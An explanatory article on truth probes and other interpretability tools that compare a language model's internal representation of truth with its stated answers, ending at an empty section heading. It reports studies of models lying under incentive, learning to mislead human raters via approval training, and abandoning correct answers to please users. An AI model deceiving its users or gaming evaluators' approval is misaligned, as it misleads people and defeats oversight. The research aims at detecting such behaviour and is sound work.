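# Comparing a Model's Internal Truth Representations with Its Stated Answers

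## What is compared, and why

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and a chat assistant built on one answers a question by continuing the conversation a word or part of a word at a time. The text it outputs is its stated answer. People with access to the model's internals can also read the numbers it computes while producing that answer, and some of those numbers differ systematically between true statements and false ones. Researchers use them to derive an internal reading, an estimate of what the model represents as true, which they can compare with the stated answer. Stephen Casper, presenting the research paper *Cognitive Dissonance*, described asking a language model and probing its internals as two ways of assessing what it believes.

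When a model's stated answer differs from the reading of its internal truth representation, the model may have learned to give answers that its evaluators accept rather than answers that its own computation supports, or the reading may be wrong. Casper mainly urged caution before settling on the first explanation.

### From text to an answer

A model splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and looks up a list of numbers for each. The lists then pass through a series of processing stages called layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) follows the prompt "New Orleans is in" through these layers. At each layer, an operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so some information from "New" is added to the list for "Orleans". A small neural network then transforms each list separately.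 The lists each layer produces are the model's activations. There is one list for every token at every layer, and in current models each list holds thousands of numbers.

The next word depends directly on only one of these lists, the one at the last layer for the last token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the final step. The model multiplies that list by a large matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a probability near zero. The program picks a token, usually a probable one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

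Suppose a question calls for YES or NO, and the model scores YES at 4.0 and NO at 2.5. The difference, 1.5, is the logit margin. If these are the only two options, softmax gives YES a probability of about 0.82. Margins of 0.1 and 5 would most likely both produce the answer YES, so the final scores already carry more information than the answer alone.

### What a probe does

A probe is a separate, much smaller model that predicts some property of a text from the larger model's activations, without receiving the text. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. They also give a simplified example in which a model represents each statement with two numbers instead of thousands.

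In an invented example, "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" produces the pair (3, 2), and "Cats are mammals" produces (1, 3). Two false statements, "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", produce (1, 0) and (0, 2). Neither number alone separates true from false, because the cats and Chicago statements share a first number of 1, and the Tokyo and sixty-one statements share a second number of 2. But adding the two numbers and subtracting 3 gives the true statements scores of 2 and 1 and the false ones −2 and −1. On a graph, the line where the score is zero runs between the two groups. A new statement at (0.5, 1) scores −1.5, so the probe classifies it as false.

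A linear probe on a real model does the same with thousands of numbers, giving each a weight before adding them up. When researchers fit the weights to tell true statements from false ones, the result is a truth probe. (How they fit the weights matters a good deal, and is a subject of its own.)

Real activations can look much like the toy example. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) fed simple statements about cities, translations and number sizes to two models of the LLaMA-2 family. They took the activations at the punctuation mark that ends each statement and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most. True and false statements separated visibly. The plotting method uses no information about which statements are true, so the separation cannot come from fitting to the truth labels. But Marks and Tegmark built each set of statements to vary in little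 except truth, which makes truth, or anything correlated with it, more likely to show up. A probe that separates the two groups has found a correlation, which, as Ferrando and colleagues stress, is no evidence that the model uses the same information to produce its output.

### Accuracy, honesty and belief

An answer is accurate if it is true, and honest if it matches what the model takes to be true. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception and repeats it is honest but inaccurate, and making it more honest would not correct the error. *Representation Engineering* (2023) divides failures of truthfulness into failures of capability and dishonesty, and points out that the usual tests check only whether the output is correct.

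In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested honesty separately from correctness. They asked each model a factual question several times in neutral terms and took a consistent reply as its belief. Then they put the model in a situation that gave it a reason to lie, such as drafting a press statement, and counted a lie whenever the new statement contradicted the earlier replies. Among the ten models they list, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more correct beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and to be less honest (−0.60). Newer systems have replaced these models, but the pattern shows that a test of correctness can be badly misleading when used as a test of honesty.

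*Truthful AI* (2021) observed that nobody can characterize honesty in an AI system without first characterizing its beliefs, and that it was unclear what beliefs, if any, a system like GPT-3 had. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by defining belief in terms of behavior. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) does much the same with the term "default belief", which means whatever the ordinary assistant consistently answers, over five samples, when it has no incentive to lie.

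Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a model has something like a belief if it internally tags a sentence as true or false and uses that tag to determine its output. They say the tag should be accurate, cohere with the model's other tags, work the same way across subjects, and affect the output. A model can meet each of these criteria to a greater or lesser degree, and they allow that language models may have no such tags. Used with that caution, "belief" refers to whatever internal state plays this role, and doesn't imply that models believe things as people do.

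The behavioral definition is easier to apply, but it fails when training has taught a model to give the acceptable answer in every setting. The model then gives that answer to the neutral question too, and the test records it as the model's belief. Only an internal reading could show a difference between the two. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true.

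### Scoring a detector

Researchers test whether a probe works by comparing its results with ground truth, which is the correct answer, known independently of the model and the probe. Suppose a model answers ten questions, and two of its answers are false according to the answer key. A probe gives each answer a suspicion score. The false answers get 0.90 and 0.40, and the eight true ones get 0.60, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05.

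The most common measure of such a detector is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen false answer scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. There are 16 such pairs here. The false answer at 0.90 scores higher than all eight true ones, and the false answer at 0.40 scores higher than seven, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC of 0 means that the detector ranks every pair backwards, so reversing its scores would give a perfect ranking.

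AUROC needs no cut-off, but acting on the scores requires one. If the probe flags everything above 0.5, it catches one of the two false answers (50%) and clears seven of the eight true ones (87.5%). The average of those two rates, about 0.69, is the balanced accuracy. A detector that never flags anything would match the probe's plain accuracy of 8 out of 10, but its balanced accuracy would be only 0.5.

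AUROC and balanced accuracy don't measure what proportion of flags are false alarms. In this example half are, and that proportion would rise if false answers were rarer, while both measures stayed the same. Both also require an answer key, so nobody can compute them for questions whose answers can't be checked.

### A disputed proof step

In an invented example, a model has written a long proof in which one step claims that every function continuous on the open interval from 0 to 1 is bounded there. A user asks whether the step is valid. The model's logits are 6.1 for YES and 3.0 for NO, a logit margin of 3.1, and it answers YES with a probability of about 0.96. A truth probe applied to the activations at the end of the step gives a probability of 0.12 that the step is true.

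Anyone who knows a little calculus can check this step. The function 1/x is continuous on that interval but grows without limit near 0, so the step is false and the probe is right. If no person could follow the step, the two numbers could still be exactly the same, but there would be no ground truth to check them against.

Since the question has only two possible answers, either the stated answer or the internal reading is right, but the numbers don't show which. A probe fitted on simple facts may not work on advanced mathematics. It may also respond to something that usually accompanies truth rather than to truth itself. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood. The model's computation may not have used whatever the probe picked up, or the model may merely have been unsure. If the model does in some sense represent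 the step as false, training may have taught it to approve such steps anyway, or it may have been playing a role set by the prompt. It is also unclear whether the user could have learned as much from the logit margin or from reading the proof more carefully, and how reassuring it should have been if the probe had agreed with the answer.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) report something close to this case in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had language models solve competition-style mathematics problems in writing, and fitted a linear probe to predict from the activations whether a solution had reached a wrong answer. On 200 new problems, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 for one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and between 0.72 and 0.85 for four others. Stated confidence was a much poorer guide, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones.

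Yuan and colleagues probably go too far in describing this as models detecting their own errors and concealing them, because a probe can score well across a set of problems just by distinguishing hard problems from easy ones. To control for this, they compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. The wrong attempts still got higher error scores, clearly in some models and barely in another. But using the probe to pick the best of several attempts worked about as well as picking at random, which suggests that much of the 0.95 reflects the problem rather than the particular solution.

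### Why anyone wants a second source

Researchers make this comparison because of how developers train models. A model first learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Later, people rate its answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out that a model that imitates human text can reproduce human mistakes, and a model trained for high ratings can output errors that the raters cannot detect. They expected these problems to persist in larger models, because they come from what training rewards rather than from limits on what models can do.

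Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make this argument precise in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Feedback cannot depend directly on facts that the evaluator does not observe. Suppose a model learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels, all of which are right. The model might learn to predict whether the code is correct, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would conclude. Both rules earn full reward in training, and they give different answers only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that training that depends only on behavior cannot guarantee the honest rule, even with perfect feedback. The theorem does not establish how often a model would learn the wrong rule, but it does mean that good answers on checkable questions cannot show which rule the model learned. This is why researchers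 working on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, have turned to studying models' internal representations.

If evaluators accept 90% of true answers and 30% of false ones, their acceptance triples the odds that an answer is true. If training raises the acceptance rate for false answers to 75%, acceptance multiplies those odds by only 1.2. The answers still look as good to evaluators as before, but this is now little evidence that they are true.

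It is less certain how far ordinary training does this. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to earn approval on reading-comprehension and programming tasks, then had people judge the answers under time limits. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness hardly changed, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24 points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later examined the code and reported serious faults in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The training program cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the reading questions were unanswerable, and the model that assigned the rewards never received the story. When they restored the full text and switched to a newer model,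 training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human judges, but the faults they found still make the original figures a poor guide to the size of the effect.

Fluri, Chandna and Carroll accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and their fix, if anything, supports this point. Training favored correct answers once the source of the rewards had the missing story and could compare answers with it. Superhuman content, meaning questions that a model may be able to answer but no person can answer or check, has no missing story to supply.

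An internal reading is attractive here because it need not depend on the evaluator's judgment. Burns and colleagues gave an early hint that it can stay accurate when the stated answers become less accurate. They began each prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, to make models more likely to continue the pattern. Most models were robust to this, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80% to 71%. The accuracy of a probe on its activations, fitted without labelled answers, stayed above 82%.

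## How a truth probe is built and how far it transfers

To build most truth probes, researchers gather statements they know to be true or false, store one list of activations for each, and fit the probe's weights to the labels. The statements are usually very simple. Marks and Tegmark used sentences such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'", so that if a probe failed, it would be unlikely that the model lacked the relevant knowledge. Burns and colleagues took a less common approach and fitted a probe without labelled answers.

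### Choosing a layer and a token

A ten-token statement in a 32-layer model produces 320 lists of activations, one for each token at each layer, and the probe usually receives one of them. Choosing the token is easier than choosing the layer, because attention never carries information backwards, so only the last token's list can draw on the whole statement. The exact position still matters. When Marks and Tegmark plotted the lists for the last word instead of the full stop after it, statements sometimes grouped by that word, so that true and false statements ending in "China" appeared together. Chat models also have a special marker at the end of each turn. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, moving a standard truth probe from the last token of the statement to that marker raised its score from 0.628 to 0.900 on answers from personas that contradict the facts.

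To choose a layer to probe, Marks and Tegmark ran an experiment on LLaMA-2-13B using two otherwise identical prompts. In one, the model had to judge the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada"; in the other, "The city of Toronto is in Canada". They ran the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing the activations at one token and layer with those from the Toronto prompt, and measured how far the output moved from FALSE toward TRUE. Replacements had an effect in three places: the city's name, the last word and full stop of the statement, and the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. The model seemed to store its verdict at the end of the statement, so they chose the last layer at which replacing the activations there had an effect, which was layer 15 for this model.

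In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose a layer using a method that takes less computation. At each layer, they took the ratio of the distance between the average activations for true and false statements to the spread within each group, then picked the layer with the highest ratio. For Llama-3.1-8B, this was layer 12. For the older Llama-2-7B, only statements about Spanish translations produced a clear peak, which suggests that some models have no good layer for a probe.

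### Fitting the weights

The usual classifier is logistic regression. In the notation of Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, h is the list of activations for one statement, μ is the average list over the training statements, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h:

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w step by step so that p is high for true statements and low for false ones. Geometrically, w is an arrow in the space of activations, and researchers call it the truth direction.

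The difference-of-means method skips the step-by-step fitting. It averages the lists for the true statements (μ⁺), averages those for the false ones (μ⁻), and subtracts:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, and p(true) = σ(θ · (h − μ))

In the invented two-number example above, the true statements were at (3, 2) and (1, 3) and the false ones at (1, 0) and (0, 2). The two means are (2, 2.5) and (0.5, 1), so θ is (1.5, 1.5), and the overall mean is (1.25, 1.75). The new statement at (0.5, 1) differs from the overall mean by (−0.75, −0.75), which gives a score of −2.25 and a probability of about 0.10. The boundary is still the line where the two numbers add up to 3.

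Logistic regression and the difference of means often give different directions on real activations. Suppose the activations also vary with the formality of a sentence, along a direction that is not perpendicular to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel out formality, because this separates the training statements more cleanly. The difference of means, θ, still points from the average false statement to the average true one, so Marks and Tegmark treat it as the better estimate of the model's truth direction. To best classify data of the same kind, they add the tilt by multiplying θ by the inverse of the covariance matrix, a table of how the activations vary together within each group. They prove that with unlimited data and equal spread in both groups, the result points in the same direction as logistic regression.

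Both methods can overfit. Poulis and colleagues fitted 4,096 weights to 1,116 statements about cities, and a probe with more weights than statements can fit almost any labelling of its training set, even a random one, so its performance is meaningful only on statements held back from training. As a control, Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and fitted four kinds of probe to the resulting activations. On held-back statements, these probes reached AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, while the same kinds of probe on the real model all reached 1.0. The separation therefore comes from what the model learned rather than from the fitting of the probe.

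### Contrast-Consistent Search

Supervised probes need labels, which people can supply only for statements they can check. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method from Burns and colleagues, replaces the labels with the logical constraint that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be correct answers to the same question.

The method starts from contrast pairs. For each question, the researcher writes one text that ends in "Yes" (x⁺) and another that ends in "No" (x⁻), and collects the last token's activations for both. The two lists differ because one text is true and the other false, but also because the final words differ. To remove the effect of the words, the researcher subtracts the average of all the "Yes" lists from each "Yes" list, and does the same for "No". A probe of the logistic form then turns each list into a probability, and training minimizes this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

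[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the second term, the probe could make the first term zero by outputting 0.5 for everything.

For the question "Are cats mammals?", a probe early in training might give the "Yes" text 0.8 and the "No" text 0.3. The first term is then (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.3² = 0.09, so the loss is 0.10. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 would give a loss of 0.25, and outputs of 0 and 0 would give a loss of 1. Training pushes the probe toward something like 0.9 and 0.1, where the loss is 0.01. To answer the question, Burns and colleagues average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives 0.9 for "Yes" with these trained values.

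A probe that gives 0.1 to the "Yes" text and 0.9 to the "No" text has the same loss, 0.01, as one that gives the opposite values. Reversing the sign of every weight turns one probe into the other. CCS can therefore sort answers into two groups, but it does not identify which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and kept the more accurate one, which requires knowing the correct answers and makes 50% the lowest possible score. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle identify the groups without those answers. A true statement joined by "and" to a false one is false, so the group containing such sentences should be the false one.

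"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" (2022) tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Averaged over five of the models, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for bias toward one answer word, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. The averages exclude T0, which had been trained on nine of the ten datasets and whose own answers were more accurate than CCS (90.5% against 77.6%). On GPT-J, the only one of the six with the same basic design as today's chat models, CCS reached 61.7%, against 56.0% for the model's own answers. The result was striking at the time because CCS was more accurate than the models' outputs without using them or any labels, but it is now mainly of historical interest.

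In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tried Burns and colleagues' method on LLaMA-30B with plain statements and their negations. Their probes reached a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", even though they had subtracted the averages as Burns and colleagues prescribe.

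Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this weakness is general. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe has zero loss if it outputs 1 and 0 for the pair when the property is present, and 0 and 1 when it is absent. In their experiments, unsupervised methods picked up whichever feature was most prominent in the activations. That feature will sometimes be truth, but nobody can know when without labels.

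### The case for a general truth direction

Burns and colleagues found some evidence that a probe fitted on one task works on others. Marks and Tegmark made the stronger claim that large enough models represent the truth of simple factual statements along a common direction. They fitted probes only on statements comparing two numbers, and in LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B these probes classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. They also found signs that the direction is more general in larger models. In the 13B model, the direction separating true from false statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the one for "x is smaller than y", while in the 70B model both kinds of statement shared the same direction.

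Truth probes detect more than how probable a text is. True sentences tend to be more probable than false ones, but for negated sentences the relation is reversed. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. Across negated statements about translations, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to tell probable from improbable text, and on datasets like these those probes did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones.

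They then tested whether the direction affects what the model outputs. The prompt contained two labelled examples and a new statement about a Spanish word, followed by "This statement is:". They scaled the probe's direction so that adding it would carry the average false statement to the average true one, and added it to the activations at the end of false statements, or subtracted it for true ones. On their scale, 0 means no effect on the model's verdict, and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE with as much confidence as it has for genuinely true ones, or the reverse. These are their results for probes fitted on statements about cities together with the negations of those statements:

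| Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

The three probes classified the translations about equally well, but in the 13B model the difference-of-means probe shifted the verdicts much more. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe has found a direction that affects the model's verdicts. A direction can also change those verdicts without being a truth direction. In the same experiment, a difference-of-means direction fitted only on probable and improbable text still scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model, although it is useless for classifying truth in general. Marks and Tegmark suspect that this is because truth and probability are so highly correlated (0.95) in the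 affirmative translations they used.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that language models develop a truth direction because it helps them predict text. In their account, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that tracks which kind of text it is reading will predict the rest better. They trained a one-layer model on data with this pattern. The model first memorized individual facts, and only much later separated true statements from false ones along a line. They found a similar pattern in ordinary pretrained models. If this account is right, we should expect normal training to produce a truth direction, but that direction would track agreement with what the model has memorized, including any errors.

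### Negated statements

The best-known failure of truth probes is on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann trained small neural networks, rather than linear probes, on late-layer activations of LLaMA-30B for affirmative statements on several subjects. Accuracy at the last layer was 0.826 on scientific facts, a subject left out of the training. On negated versions of such facts, like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it was 0.408, which is worse than guessing. When they added the affirmative scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 0.526. They concluded that the probes had learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not in general.

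Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe might detect what they call close association instead of truth. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, so a probe that detects this association will classify both "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France" as true.

In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed a more exact account, which Poulis and colleagues summarize, in which models represent truth along two directions. Along the general direction, true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other, whether or not they contain a negation. Along the polarity-dependent direction, the sides are reversed for negated statements, so false negated statements lie on the same side as true affirmative ones.

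Suppose, for illustration, that the general component is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, while the polarity-dependent component is +2 for true affirmative and false negated statements and −2 for the rest. The two components always have the same sign in affirmative statements, so a probe fitted on those alone cannot tell them apart and in effect adds them. True affirmative statements get 3 and false ones get −3, so the probe separates them perfectly. But true negated statements get 1 − 2 = −1 and false ones get −1 + 2 = +1, so the probe mislabels every negated statement. If the training set contains equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the polarity-dependent component averages out and the general one remains.

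This remedy works fairly well. *Social Priors* (2026) used the method of Bürger and colleagues to fit a general direction that separated affirmative and negated statements perfectly. On 200 held-out statements in each of 15 models, the same direction had a median AUROC of 0.96. But with the cut-off set to allow 1% false positives, it caught a median of only half the cases.

Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between the general and polarity-dependent directions depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe fitted on affirmative statements about cities separated new true and false affirmative statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, meaning that it gave false statements higher truth scores than true ones. Testing the probe only on affirmative statements would not have revealed this. At layer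 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. By the middle layers the general direction dominated, and the same probe handled negation well. The two-direction picture therefore seems to describe a stage in the model's processing and not its final result.

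A badly chosen layer cannot be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed at the end of the network. The model probably matters too. For each of six topics, Bao and colleagues fitted a probe on affirmative statements and tested it on negated ones. The probes transferred on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, on four for Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They conclude that earlier failures came from the models and not from the probing method. But they count any AUROC above chance (0.5) as success, which is a very weak standard, and they probed the 8B models at layers 12 and 13, where the polarity-dependent direction is still strong. Their results are better evidence that transfer improves with capability than that the problem is solved. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026)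 still reports that negation causes probes to fail on medical questions, as does a change in the source of the questions. A change in register, or style of language, did little harm.

### Instructions, reasoning steps and conversations

Besides the layer, Poulis and colleagues varied the prompt, adding the instruction "Is the following correct?" before each statement and the word "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth direction with the instruction was nearly at right angles to the direction without it, while differently worded instructions gave similar directions. The most likely explanation is that a model processes a statement differently when it has to judge it than when it only reads it. The instruction also helped some probes transfer. Probes fitted on equations with two operations worked poorly on simple facts without it but reached an AUROC of 0.96 with it.

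Their results on reasoning are less encouraging. They built statements that take more and more steps to verify. The factual statements ranged from "The city of Paris is in France" to counts over lists, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. The arithmetic statements ranged from one operation to three. Probes fitted on single facts transferred to negations and to pairs of facts joined by "and", but not to counting over longer lists. A probe fitted on lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe fitted on the five-city lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained much information that the transferred probe missed. In arithmetic, a probe fitted on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three.

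Some of this is probably not the probe's fault. Poulis and colleagues did not measure how well the models themselves answered, and a model with 2 to 9 billion parameters that has to judge (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 without writing anything down may simply not have worked it out. The statements also get longer as the steps increase. Much larger models might do better. Still, a disputed step in a long proof resembles the counting task much more than it resembles a fact about Paris, and a good score on facts is weak evidence about such a step. (Researchers have also tested transfer from easy to hard questions directly, in experiments that stand in for uncheckable ones.)

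A probe can also fail when other text follows the false statement. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned 5,202 labelled statements into scripted conversations for two 8-billion-parameter models. Probes fitted on single statements transferred well to short conversations that ended with the assistant's true or false claim. When small talk followed the claim, these probes transferred very poorly, and so did probes fitted on the short conversations. The last token still has access to everything before it, but its activations now have little to do with the claim.

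Ending every conversation with a fixed phrase that asked the model whether the conversation contained a lie greatly improved transfer. A control phrase that asked for the number of letters in the conversation also helped, though less, so part of the gain came from giving every text the same ending. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted the average activations of each topic and format before testing, but a user with a single conversation to check would not have those averages.

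Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a kind of falsehood closer to the one that motivates the whole comparison. They asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct science and mathematics questions, then asked again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and named a preferred answer. They kept the cases in which the model dropped its original answer for the user's. Probes fitted on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics transferred well from one of these to another. On the answers changed to please the user, probes fitted on other kinds of truth reached only 0.62. In the base version of the model, before the training that turns it into an assistant, they reached 0.74. (The probes also failed when the prompt led the user to expect falsehoods, which raises the separate question of whether they read the expected answer.)

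When Ying and colleagues fitted a single probe on all the kinds of data, it did well on each of them. They argue that models contain truth directions at every level of generality, and that a probe fitted on one dataset picks up a mixture of general and specific ones. If they are right, a probe transfers poorly because its training data failed to isolate the general direction, even though that direction exists. This explains the conflicting results in the literature well, but it is less useful in practice. The joint probe detected flattery because its training data included labelled examples of flattery. If assistant training has produced another kind of false answer that nobody has recognized, nobody can add examples of it to the training set.

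Probes can also be sensitive to smaller changes, such as paraphrases and typing errors. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) lists this sensitivity, along with weak transfer between datasets, in its summary of recent work.

### What the wording alone predicts

A probe's high score may owe nothing to the model's internals if the labels can be guessed from the text. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured how guessable the labels are in Marks and Tegmark's datasets by training text classifiers on counts of short sequences of letters and words in each statement, without using a language model's activations. A probe's score is evidence about what the model computes only if it exceeds these classifiers' accuracy.

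The floor was near chance within most of the datasets, but between 0.97 and 0.99 within the two number datasets. A sentence that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true, and a classifier can learn this without comparing any numbers. A probe's score of 0.99 on held-out statements from these two datasets is therefore almost no evidence that it has found a representation of truth.

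Transfer between datasets is a much harder test for a text classifier, because the words it learns from one dataset are of little use in another. When Garg trained on the number statements and tested on the Spanish translations, a classifier that used only the wording scored 0.49, about what guessing would score. The published probes scored 0.97 on the same transfer, which covers 94% of the distance between the classifier's score and a perfect one. When the training data was statements about cities and their negations and the test data was negated translations, the classifier scored 0.50 and the probes scored 0.96 to 0.99.

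Garg's check supports the claim of a general truth direction better than any accuracy within a single dataset could, at least for simple facts in the LLaMA-2 models. It rules out surface features of the text as an explanation, but not another property that accompanies truth in both datasets. Marks and Tegmark say their statements are too uncontroversial to separate "true" from "commonly believed".

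## Readings from features, written explanations and running answers

A truth probe detects only what its designer chose before fitting it. It can't show that a model represents its user as a Russian speaker or the conversation as a possible test, and few people would think to fit a probe for Russian-speaking users in advance. Some other tools read activations without a preset target, so they can reveal content that nobody was looking for.

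### Features and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a direction or learned component in the activations that responds to one recognizable thing, such as the Russian language or a number ending in 91. The truth directions described above are features that researchers found using labelled statements or contrast pairs. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small network trained on the activations of a larger model, finds features without either. It learns a large dictionary of directions (d₁, d₂ and so on) and rebuilds each list of activations h as a weighted sum of them:

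ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The directions and the constant list b are the same for every text. The strengths f₁ to fₙ are never negative, and the network computes them afresh for each list. In the standard version, training minimizes the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the strengths:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The directions have a fixed length, so the network can reduce the penalty only by lowering their strengths. Most strengths fall to zero, and a list of several thousand numbers becomes a sum of perhaps a few dozen directions out of many thousands. Any one text involves only a few of the things a model can represent, so the dictionary with the lowest penalty tends to give each common thing its own direction.

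A person or another model has to label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and guessing what they have in common. Features can also be missing, because the dictionary covers only what was common in the autoencoder's training text. The method is still in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include work on a variant called turn-averaged sparse autoencoders.

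### Turning activations into text

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their method produces sentences instead of a list of features. It starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbalizer, gets a prompt asking it to explain some activations. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the researchers replace that token's numbers with the activations of one token at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs. The other copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activations came from. It receives the paragraphs, but not the original text or activations, and outputs its own list of numbers.

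Both copies are trained to reduce the squared difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights to shrink this error. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activations, and training makes those that led to smaller errors more likely. A penalty keeps the explanations from drifting too far from ordinary language. Success is usually measured by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always outputting the average activations, and 1 if it rebuilds the originals perfectly. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

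The two copies of the model write nonsense at first, because they have never received a late layer's activations in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on guesses from Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and wrote down what a language model might be thinking at the end of each. So the explanations begin as imitations of those guesses, and only the later training ties them to the activations.

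To test whether the explanations are related to the model's output, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation and edited related words to match. They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. About half the time, the couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house".

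Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The written explanations mentioned the language long before the model wrote in it, and in one case before the prompt contained any plausible cue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which only the prompt had been translated into English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted mention is stronger evidence than the answer to a direct question, because a tool asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can guess from what sounds plausible.

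### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

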